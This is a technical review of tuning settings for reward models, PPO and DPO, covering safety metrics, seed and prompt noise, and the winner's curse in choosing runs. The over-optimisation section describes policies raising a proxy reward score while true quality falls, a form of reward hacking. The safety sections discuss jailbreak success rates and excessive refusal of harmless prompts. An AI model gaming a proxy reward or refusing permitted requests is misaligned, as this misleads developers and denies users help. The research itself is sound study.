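After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models, and the artificial copy with perfect accuracy and low variance accounts for part of the negative correlation. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

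The best reward model also depended on the starting model. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models, and no single reward model gave the highest true reward for all of them. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce a matching rise in true reward.

Comparing reward models at fixed settings can therefore be misleading. A reward model with low variance may look weak after one epoch only because the run was too short or the KL penalty too strong for its small score differences.

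### Over-optimisation

If training continues for long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then used PPO to train language models against these.

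The same problem occurs when choosing the best of n answers. In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the large one scored it at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the small model scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the large one scored it at −0.34.

Random error in the reward model explains part of the shortfall. If the model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the score. Such noise would slow the gains but doesn't explain why the true reward declines, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops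 being true once answers become very long.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For PPO, the following formula fitted the true reward, measured from its starting level:

R(d) = d · (u − v · ln d)

The constants u and v (α and β in the original) depend on the reward model. u sets how fast the reward rises at the start, and v sets how strong over-optimisation is. The reward peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1), where it equals v · d. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the reward model, u stayed about the same and v fell.

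As an invented example, suppose two reward models both have u = 0.5, with v = 0.20 for the weaker model and 0.16 for the stronger.

| KL divergence | True reward, weaker reward model | True reward, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| 150 | −0.01 | 1.21 |

The weaker reward model works best near a KL divergence of 20 and the stronger one near 70. A developer who tuned for the weaker model and then switched to the stronger one would gain 0.27, and retuning would raise the gain to 0.44. Using the weaker model with settings tuned for the stronger one would lose 30% of the reward the weaker model could give at its best settings.

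DPO can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Tuning the KL coefficient with the reward model

Ivison and colleagues found that the best KL coefficient depended on the reward model. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. With the 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the coefficient fell, but the 70B reward model did better with lower values. They therefore used 0.0325 for the large reward models and 0.05 for the small ones, so the modest differences they report between reward models were measured after some retuning.

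An idealised calculation shows how the coefficient should change. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the exact solution of the penalised objective has a KL divergence of

K = s² / (2λ²), so λ = s / √(2K)

where λ is the KL coefficient. Raising the best K from 20 to 70, as in the example, means cutting λ by nearly half. Because λ is also proportional to s, a stronger reward model might need a higher coefficient than a weaker one if its scores are more spread out. Real runs stop short of the exact solution, so the formula suggests where to begin a search, not where it will end.

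The amount of preference data matters for the same reason. Under Aouad and colleagues' bound, KL divergence should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons would justify only about 0.7 more KL divergence, so modest additions to a large dataset hardly call for retuning. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. They also found that a single pass over four times as much data helped, but four passes over the same data did not.

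The same search should include the length of the run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL coefficient, so a larger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their other settings. Where it holds, a developer can compare checkpoints from one run instead of repeating the run with several coefficients. Language model size made less difference, since the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

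### Settings to vary or inputs to make

A search can treat the choice among existing datasets as another setting. It can also vary the proportions of a mix or the rule that turns several scores into one preference. In a comparison of 14 datasets, someone already using UltraFeedback with averaged scores had nothing to gain by switching. Someone using Nectar could gain 1.8 points, far less than the 9.5-point spread across all 14.

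The prompts for PPO are just as easy to vary because they need no labels. Training on prompts from GSM8K's own training set with a 70B reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% for the SFT checkpoint to 62%. Adding mathematics and programming prompts, which was meant to improve the model in general, lowered the average score from 62.8 to 62.4 for the 13B model and from 65.8 to 58.9 for an 8B model based on Llama 3.

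A developer can download a reward model in minutes, but Malik and colleagues' results favour building one from the model being trained. At 13B parameters, this took Ivison and colleagues about 10 hours, and the PPO run that followed took 60. Reward model training also has its own settings. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs, the starting model and the data.

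A search over preference data is limited to existing datasets unless it can make new preference pairs. Collecting labels from people may take weeks, but the best datasets in Ivison and colleagues' comparison were labeled by a language model, and a program can produce more such data by itself. It can also have the current model write new answers, label them and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds v · d · ln k to the true reward. A search allowed to do this may therefore exceed the best score among existing datasets and reward models.

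## How safety results vary with the same settings

Safety can vary with training choices even more than helpfulness does. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the share of safe answers from a 7B model trained with DPO ranged from 55% to almost 100%. But there is much less evidence for safety than for helpfulness. Most of it comes from studies that changed the training data or used supervised fine-tuning, and few researchers have varied β or the KL coefficient and reported safety for each run.

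### How researchers measure safety

The simplest measure is the safe-answer rate, the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge labels safe. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The judge may be a language model or a program that labels any answer safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

A cost model gives a finer measure. Developers train it like a reward model, except that the pairs show which answer is more harmful, so a higher score means more harm. They also use separate labels to set the zero point, usually so that safe answers score below zero.

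Neither measure penalises excessive refusal, so researchers also use benchmarks such as XSTest. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

The choice of benchmark or metric can reverse a conclusion about safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. The model scored as less harmful than before on one benchmark and more harmful on another. When a 1B model was trained on general instructions, its share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the share of requests it complied with rose.

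### DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Labels show which answer in each pair is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each answer is safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. In the table, a lower harmfulness score is better, and helpfulness is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's developers.

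| Version | Safe answers | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 41.6% | 1.50 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −0.97 | −4.19 |
| + extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −3.50 | −1.62 |
| + no pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | −4.88 | 2.46 |
| + no pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | −6.82 | −2.86 |
| DPO on new answers, round 1 | 86.7% | −5.23 | −3.22 |
| DPO on new answers, round 2 | 99.7% | −8.83 | −3.27 |
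| DPO on new answers, round 4 | 99.9% | −11.07 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | −12.08 | 1.69 |
| PPO + extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | −12.33 | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues' first two changes to DPO improved both safety and helpfulness. They did extra supervised fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers, which brought the starting model closer to the preference data, and then removed the pairs with two unsafe answers, which had trained the model to prefer one unsafe answer over another. Also removing the pairs with two safe answers raised the safe-answer rate by 15 points but lowered helpfulness by 5.3. Every remaining pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, so nothing in the data showed which of two safe answers was more useful.

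Repeated rounds of DPO made the model as safe as PPO did. In each round, the model wrote new answers, a reward model labelled them, and the latest model became the reference policy. But helpfulness stayed near −3, more than 4 points below PPO's. Training on a model's own answers can also fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests, including one that used the model's own answers and β = 0.1.

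PPO's safety depended less on the choice of pairs, but its helpfulness varied widely.

| Pairs used for PPO | Safe answers | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | −12.08 | 1.69 |
| None with two unsafe answers | 92.6% | −9.12 | 5.88 |
| Only one safe and one unsafe answer | 94.9% | −4.51 | −8.04 |

The safe-answer rate stayed above 92%, while helpfulness varied by almost 14 points. With only mixed pairs, the reward model learned only about safety, and the language model often refused to answer. A search that compared the two filtered versions by safe-answer rate alone would choose the mixed-pairs version, although it was much less helpful.

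These results are little evidence of how much the usual settings matter. Xu and colleagues kept DPO's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and β at 0.1, and varied only the batch size. The 44.5-point range for DPO therefore comes from changes to the starting model and the data. A search over the learning rate and β could not have made those changes, or avoided the 34-point loss that one preference dataset caused in the comparison of 14 datasets.

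### Few sweeps over β, with conflicting results

Two papers found opposite effects of β on safety. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which uses DPO to train a small add-on for an existing model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced toxicity from about 0.24 to 0.12, with little further gain at 0.7. The answers also became less fluent. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from about 10.8 to 13.2, and then to more than 14 at β = 0.7. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), which trains a 7B Mistral model against another model that writes attacks, a lower β consistently made the Mistral model less harmful.

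The two effects of β that Kruzhilov identified could explain the conflict. A higher β means a smaller target margin but can also mean larger updates, so it may move the model less or more, depending on the optimiser and the length of the run. The loss of fluency in the first experiment suggests that the model moved further from its starting point as β rose, although in theory a higher β should keep it closer. A rule such as "lower β for safety" is therefore unlikely to hold across training setups.

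In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) also measured helpfulness and refusals of harmless requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several values of β, using DPO, a safety-focused variant called SafeDPO, and their own loss, Suan. At β = 0.01, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, and its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. Changing β did not predictably control how far DPO or SafeDPO moved the model from the reference policy.

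Suan separates the preference signal from the pull towards the reference policy:

L = −log σ(log π(a|x) − log π(b|x) + τ) + β · Σ log cosh(½ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))

The sum runs over both answers in the pair, and τ is a constant that gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The second term is zero when the model gives both answers the same probabilities as the reference policy, and it grows as either probability moves away in either direction. Here β has only one function, and raising it steadily brought the model closer to the reference policy. Suan refused fewer harmless requests and gave more helpful answers than DPO and SafeDPO at every β tested. This is good evidence that the loss is easier to tune, but the experiment used only one learning rate, and DPO might have done better with another.

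The safety sweeps cover only a handful of β values, whereas Mahadik and colleagues, studying helpfulness, trained 70 configurations across five model sizes and varied the learning rate and β together. The evidence for PPO is weaker still, because Xu and colleagues varied the KL coefficient on dialogue and programming but not on SafeRLHF. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) finds a similar gap in research on supervised fine-tuning, where most teams run each experiment once with fixed settings and rarely vary the learning rate or optimiser. It also cites conflicting results on longer training, with one team seeing harmfulness fall slightly between one and five epochs and another seeing it rise.

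### How later fine-tuning damages safety

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular use, and this can weaken its safety even if the new data are harmless. Kim, Kwak and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from poor settings in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 ordinary instructions, and varied the batch size, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the number of batches combined into each update. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was 15.96% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.62% with the best settings. The best settings also raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

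Larger batches and lower learning rates generally preserved safety better, as did combining more batches into each update, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted, but at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, while MT-Bench scores held steady or improved.

Kim and colleagues think safety depends on a narrower region of parameter values than general ability does. To test this, they added random noise to the original model's parameters. Safety disappeared at a certain noise level, while helpfulness declined only slowly. Fine-tuned models that had moved further from their original parameters also tended to be less safe. If this explanation is right, large or noisy updates can move a model out of the safe region without visibly changing its ordinary answers.

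The wider tests show a drawback that did not appear in the MT-Bench results. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best settings for three models trained on Dolly. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and a separate set of harmless prompts.

| Model | AdvBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Score on harmless prompts |
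|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

All three models became safer but did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues reject the view that fine-tuning inevitably makes a model less safe. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue from theory that beyond some point, further gains in capability must reduce safety. The two positions are compatible because a badly chosen configuration can leave room to improve both safety and capability, and the trade-off appears once that room is gone.

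The learning rate also mattered in other experiments, though they don't support a single best value. *AsFT* (2025) tested two defences that add safety examples to the training data. Both worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose quickly outside it. AsFT's own method, which penalises parameter changes in directions likely to reduce safety, worked over a wider range.

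Vishnubhotla and colleagues tracked four models over five epochs of training on five datasets, with four configurations for each pairing of model and dataset. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then improved. Some of the variation came from broken answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, a 4B Qwen model answered harmful prompts with single letters, and the judge marked many of these as unsafe. The most accurate version trained this way had a harmfulness rate of 49%, largely because it could no longer write a proper answer. A search that minimised this rate would partly select for coherent text.

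### The ceiling effect in safety scores

A safe-answer rate cannot exceed 100%, so the headroom is at most the gap between the human-tuned baseline and 100%. For PPO on SafeRLHF, that gap is half a percentage point. Even a perfect search would seem to gain almost nothing, however many faults the model still had.

Small gains in points can still matter. A model that receives a million harmful requests gives 10,000 unsafe answers at a safe-answer rate of 99%, and 1,000 at 99.9%. The trouble is that an ordinary benchmark can barely detect the difference. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the expected numbers of unsafe answers are about five and one half. Even a model with no unsafe answers could have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, since

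(1 − 0.006)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.04

and a model with that rate would therefore pass all 520 prompts about 4% of the time.

A cost model's scores can still differ when nearly all answers are already safe. Between the second and fourth rounds of DPO in the SafeRLHF experiments, the safe-answer rate rose only from 99.7% to 99.9%, while the harmfulness score fell from −8.83 to −11.07. However, a lower score may only mean that the tuned model refuses more firmly, which is not necessarily an improvement.

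Harder prompts are a better remedy. Kim and colleagues also tried A-GEM, a training method that uses stored safety examples to block updates that would damage safety. With A-GEM, only 3 of the 520 AdvBench attacks on Llama 2 succeeded (0.58%), compared with 43.9% of WildJailbreak attacks. The WildJailbreak result shows ample room for improvement, whereas AdvBench alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

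Models with the same perfect safety score can also differ greatly in usefulness. Kim and colleagues trained models on examples designed to make them obey every request, and got the AdvBench attack success rate down to 0% in two ways. The best ordinary settings gave an MT-Bench score of 3.03, and averaging the parameters during training gave 4.62. A search that used only the safety score could not have told the two models apart.

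Excessive refusal is the extreme case. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained models to refuse rewritten versions of ordinary instructions, and their attack success rate on AdvBench fell to zero. That rate does not measure excessive refusal, so the paper also tested the models on 200 ordinary instructions that were not in the training data.

### Headroom when safety and helpfulness pull apart

If developers care about both safety and helpfulness, there may be no single best configuration. They can plot each run's safety score against its helpfulness score. A run lies on the trade-off curve if no other run is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A search can improve on a run below the curve without lowering either score, but among runs on the curve, higher safety comes with lower helpfulness.

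Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, measured such a curve. Their method, PD-DPO, first trains a model for helpfulness with DPO and then trains a second one that balances helpfulness against harm. The aim is to maximise

average reward − safety weight × average cost − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the next table, harmlessness is the cost-model score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The last row uses PD-IPO, a related method with a squared loss, and its safety weight is on a different scale. The margins of error are about 0.2 to 0.8 points for harmlessness and 0.3 to 0.5 for helpfulness.

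| Method, Llama 3 8B | Safety weight | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-DPO | 1 | 5.64 | 3.57 |
| PD-DPO | 1.5 | 8.87 | 3.49 |
| PD-DPO | 2 | 12.17 | 2.83 |
| PD-DPO | 3 | 13.63 | 2.65 |
| PD-IPO | 0.75 | 16.07 | 6.20 |

Someone using PD-DPO with a safety weight of 2 could gain up to 1.46 points in harmlessness or 0.74 in helpfulness by switching to another PD-DPO run. But every run that improves one score lowers the other, so the headroom is zero if any loss is unacceptable.

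If the developer accepts some exchange, the headroom depends on the rate. Let h be helpfulness, s harmlessness, and k the value of one point of harmlessness in points of helpfulness. The headroom over a baseline with scores h₀ and s₀ is then

max(h + k · s) − (h₀ + k · s₀)

With k = 0.1, the best PD-DPO run has a safety weight of 1.5, and the headroom is 0.33. With k = 0.5, the best weight is 3 and the headroom is 0.55. A developer can also set a minimum safety score and maximise helpfulness above it. A minimum of 12 leaves nothing to gain over the baseline, while a minimum of 8 leaves 0.66 points. An estimate of headroom is therefore of little use until the developer has decided how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

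Choosing settings for safety alone can make a model much less useful for little gain in safety, especially when the model is already close to fully safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on GSM8K with SafeLoRA, a method that corrects parameter changes likely to reduce safety. The safest version gave harmful answers to 2.50% of prompts and solved 49.7% of the mathematics problems. The most accurate version gave harmful answers to 3.18% and solved 67.8%. Choosing the safest version would avoid about 13 harmful answers out of 1,840 but reduce accuracy by 18 percentage points. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a fixed safety penalty of 30 strongly enforced safety but made many answers much less helpful, while a penalty that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreaks unsafe.

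Some settings improve both safety and reasoning. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) varied the share of sampled answers used for training, and 75% gave the best results on both for all three models tested. Changing the method produced larger gains. On an 8B model, two additions designed to preserve usefulness cut refusals on XSTest from 14.4% to 1.2% and raised reasoning accuracy from 78.9% to 80.6%.

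For Llama 3, switching from PD-DPO to PD-IPO also improved the whole trade-off curve between harmlessness and helpfulness. Compared with the baseline at a safety weight of 2, the switch added 3.9 points of harmlessness and 3.4 of helpfulness, so changing the method could achieve more than tuning PD-DPO alone. With Qwen2.5 7B, PD-IPO was much more harmless than any PD-DPO run, but PD-DPO with a weight of 1 was more helpful, by 4.83 to 3.19. The cost and reward models used as judges came from the same project as the training data, which may have favoured methods that fit those data closely.

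As with helpfulness, a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of a new method. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) shortens both answers in each pair to the same length, so that DPO trains mainly on the beginning, where a refusal usually appears. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the safe-answer rate from 45.2% to 82.1% with a Mistral model, but only from 78.3% to 87.3% with a Llama model. Xu and colleagues had gained 40 points with ordinary DPO by improving the starting checkpoint and the choice of pairs, so similar changes might have produced part of the Mistral gain without a new method.

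## Noise and proxy scores in choosing the best run

The gains calculated so far depend on the highest-scoring run being the best one. But a configuration's score varies somewhat with the random seed used in training and the prompts used in testing, so a search that keeps the highest score favours lucky runs as well as good ones. If the score measures the wrong thing, a longer search can make the result worse.

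### Why the winning score is too high

Let t be a configuration's true quality, the average score it would get over many seeds and prompts. One run scores m = t + e, where e is random error. Suppose that t has mean μ and standard deviation τ across configurations, that e has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that both are normal and independent. The best estimate of t from the score is then

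E[t | m] = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (m − μ)

The fraction is the slope of a regression of true quality on score, which equals their covariance, τ², divided by the variance of the scores, τ² + σ². It is the share of a run's apparent lead over the mean that is real, on average. The same share applies to the winner, because the other runs' scores carry no information about the error in its score.

Suppose the runs' true quality has a standard deviation of τ = 50 Elo points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ = 25. True differences then account for a 0.8 share of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of √(50² + 25²), or 55.9, so the best-scoring of 100 runs scores on average 2.508 × 55.9 = 140 points above the mean. Its true quality is on average about 0.8 × 140 = 112 points above the mean.

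| Random trials | Apparent lead over the mean | True lead of the chosen run | Lead if scores had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 69 | 77 |
| 100 | 140 | 112 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 181 | 145 | 162 |

Noise increases the measured gain from a search and reduces the real gain. If a person keeps the best of 10 runs and a search keeps the best of 100, the search's run appears to be 54 points better but is really 43 points better. Retesting only one of the two runs makes the comparison less accurate. Replacing only the person's score with a fresh one gives a gap of 71 points, and replacing only the search's gives 26.

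*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the version with the best score. With 16 test questions, the winner's real lead was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The paper predicted this share with a formula that animal breeders have long used to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Across settings and numbers of questions, the predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. In longer loops that reused the same questions to choose among new versions, final scores exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

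The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites had failed badly. It could also be too optimistic for preference tuning sweeps, since a few ruined models raise τ without making the good configurations easier to tell apart. If the good configurations have a standard deviation of only 20 points and σ is still 25, the share falls from 0.8 to 0.39.

### Variation between training seeds

The random seed sets the order of the training examples and, in some methods, the starting values of newly added parameters. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 7B Mistral model three times with SimPO, changing only the seed, and got length-controlled win rates of 30.4%, 30.9% and 33.0% on AlpacaEval 2. The standard deviation is 1.4 points, as large as the best alternative loss's lead over DPO in the comparison of eight losses. The paper's own method, GAPO, had a smaller standard deviation of 0.7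 points and beat SimPO by 3.1 points on average. GAPO scored higher with the seed used during development than with any of the three new seeds.

The number of seeds needed to detect a true difference D between two methods, with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, is about

2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / D)²

for each method. With σ = 1.37 and D = 1.4, that is about 20 seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used this formula after a disappointing discovery about supervised fine-tuning. They had built several datasets to improve a model's reasoning in Greek, then retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The scores also look less like a bell curve than like an occasional failure, which a developer who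 trains only two seeds could easily miss.

Preference tuning may make results less sensitive to the random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO usually had this effect, though it tested political leanings, not quality. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained models to describe their own internal states, DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was much larger than its variation across five seeds. Smaller gains are harder to distinguish from noise. In *QLPO* (2026), the standard deviation of GRPO's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for another, and the paper's new method led by only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

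An average score can also hide larger variation on some types of problem. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, used two seeds for SimPO and two for KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall. The KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but differed by 6.5 points on problems with four events.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 base models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using two seeds for each model. The seed, which changed only the order of the examples, accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded. The pretraining data accounted for 49% and the particular pretraining run for 32%.

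Mahadik and colleagues trained each DPO configuration with one seed, so their sweep cannot separate real differences between configurations (τ) from noise (σ). Most of the large spread at 4B would still be real even with a fair amount of noise. Sixteen normal draws have an expected range of about 3.53 standard deviations, so a spread of 295 Elo points suggests a standard deviation of 84. If the noise had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 91% of the gap between the best and worst configurations, or 269 points, would be real. The order of the best few configurations is much less certain.

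### Variation between sets of prompts

A win rate near 50% on n prompts has a standard error of about 50/√n percentage points. For 200 prompts, that is 3.5 points, or about 25 Elo points, which is the value of σ in the example above. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the error.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared variants of DPO on one set of 400 prompts and another of 800. The 95% intervals were about ±5 points on the smaller set and ±3.5 on the larger. One 1B model, trained with a variant called γ-PO, won 47.3% of comparisons with DPO on the smaller set and 54.6% on the larger, against the same DPO model and with the same judge. At 8B, the variant that scored highest on the smaller set fell from 68.0% to 65.3% on the larger. Picking the top scorer probably explains only part of that fall, because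 SimPO dropped by a similar amount, from 61.0% to 58.9%.

Standard benchmarks have errors of similar size. In *AlphaPO* (2025), AlpacaEval 2 win rates had standard errors of about 1.4 points, and most 95% intervals on Arena-Hard were about ±2 points. For an 8B Llama model, SimPO led DPO by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed it by 1.3 on Arena-Hard. Human votes are noisy too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare anonymous answers. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

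Developers can reduce much of this noise without training again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error from the choice of questions and the error from the random sampling of answers. If two models answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard, and much of the error from the choice of questions cancels in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

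Averaging several answers to each question reduces the sampling error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if each model answers each problem once and the analysis doesn't pair their scores by problem. Pairing and averaging together lower this to between 2 and 4 points. Neither reduces the noise from the training seed, which only more training runs can average out.

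### Over-tuning

With equal, independent errors, the formula implies that a longer search still improves the true quality of the chosen run on average, but a particular search can replace a good configuration with a worse one that scored better by chance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the error on new data of the configuration currently ranked best, minus the lowest such error among all configurations ranked best so far. The paper divides this difference by the largest improvement over the starting configuration. If a search starts at an error of 20% on new data, reaches 15% and ends at 16%, it has lost a fifth of its gain.

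A reanalysis of published searches over standard machine-learning algorithms excluded those that barely improved on their starting point. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. One collection of experiments had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their searches. None of these searches involved preference tuning, so the percentages may not carry over.

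Search methods that learn from earlier scores may be more exposed to this, because they can return to regions that scored well by luck. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) looked for extra reward signals for reinforcement learning, using random search and an adaptive method called CMA-ES. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search, and the best random one 0.610. When three finalists per method were retested with ten new seeds per task, the best scores were 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than before, but all three random-search finalists scored higher, so luck is not the whole explanation. The new seeds may also have made the tasks easier or harder.

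The risk is greatest when the starting point is already good. Suppose every alternative is really 20 Elo points worse than the human-tuned baseline, whose quality is known exactly, and σ is 25. Each alternative then has a 21% chance of looking better than the baseline. The chance that at least one looks better is 91% with ten alternatives and nearly 100% with a hundred. Hu and Tang prove that in such a case, testing more candidates at a time makes harmful changes more frequent, even though every accepted change looks like a gain.

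The shrinkage formula suggests that if alternatives differ from the baseline by μ on average, with μ negative, the search should switch only when the measured gain exceeds −μ · σ²/τ². For μ = −20, τ = 20 and σ = 25, the threshold is 31 points. In Hu and Tang's complete runs, however, a rule of this kind did no better than accepting any measured improvement. The rule needs good estimates of μ and τ, and it assumes fresh test questions for every decision, but these runs reused test questions.

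### Choosing by the wrong score

More seeds and prompts don't help if the score measures something other than the desired quality. For a proxy score that has correlation ρ with true quality, and with both normally distributed, the expected true lead of the best of n random trials is

ρ · τ · c

where c is the same constant as before, 2.508 for 100 trials. Pure noise is the special case ρ = τ/√(τ² + σ²), or 0.89 in the example, which again gives 112 points. If ρ is negative, the result gets worse as c grows.

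Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training, was a poor guide for choosing a configuration, although it takes little compute to calculate. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave a mean normalised regret of 0.50 on the fixed tests, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven together. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat. A random choice would probably have done at least as well, since most configurations seem to score in the upper part of the range.

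Low loss is an unreliable guide to the best run, partly because β appears in the loss. A pair with a margin of 50 has a loss of 0.47 at β = 0.01 and 0.13 at β = 0.04, although the model's answers are the same. Even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and the overall score ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B.

Pooled over all sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and chat quality was 0.18. With this value as ρ and τ = 50, a search of 100 trials would gain 23 Elo points instead of 125. In the preliminary searches that minimised validation loss, the correlation with chat quality at 1.7B was −0.45, which gives an expected loss of 35 points after 10 random trials and 56 after 100. This fits the search's actual choice at that size, which was close to the worst for chat. Validation loss was still useful for the fixed tests at 4B and 14B, where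 the same searches found the best configuration.

Downstream benchmarks are better proxies, but they often disagree. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which measures how similarly they ranked the same configurations. The last column shows the rank correlation between two AI judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, on the combined chat score of the nine shared configurations.

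| Model | Among chat benchmarks | Among fixed tests | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

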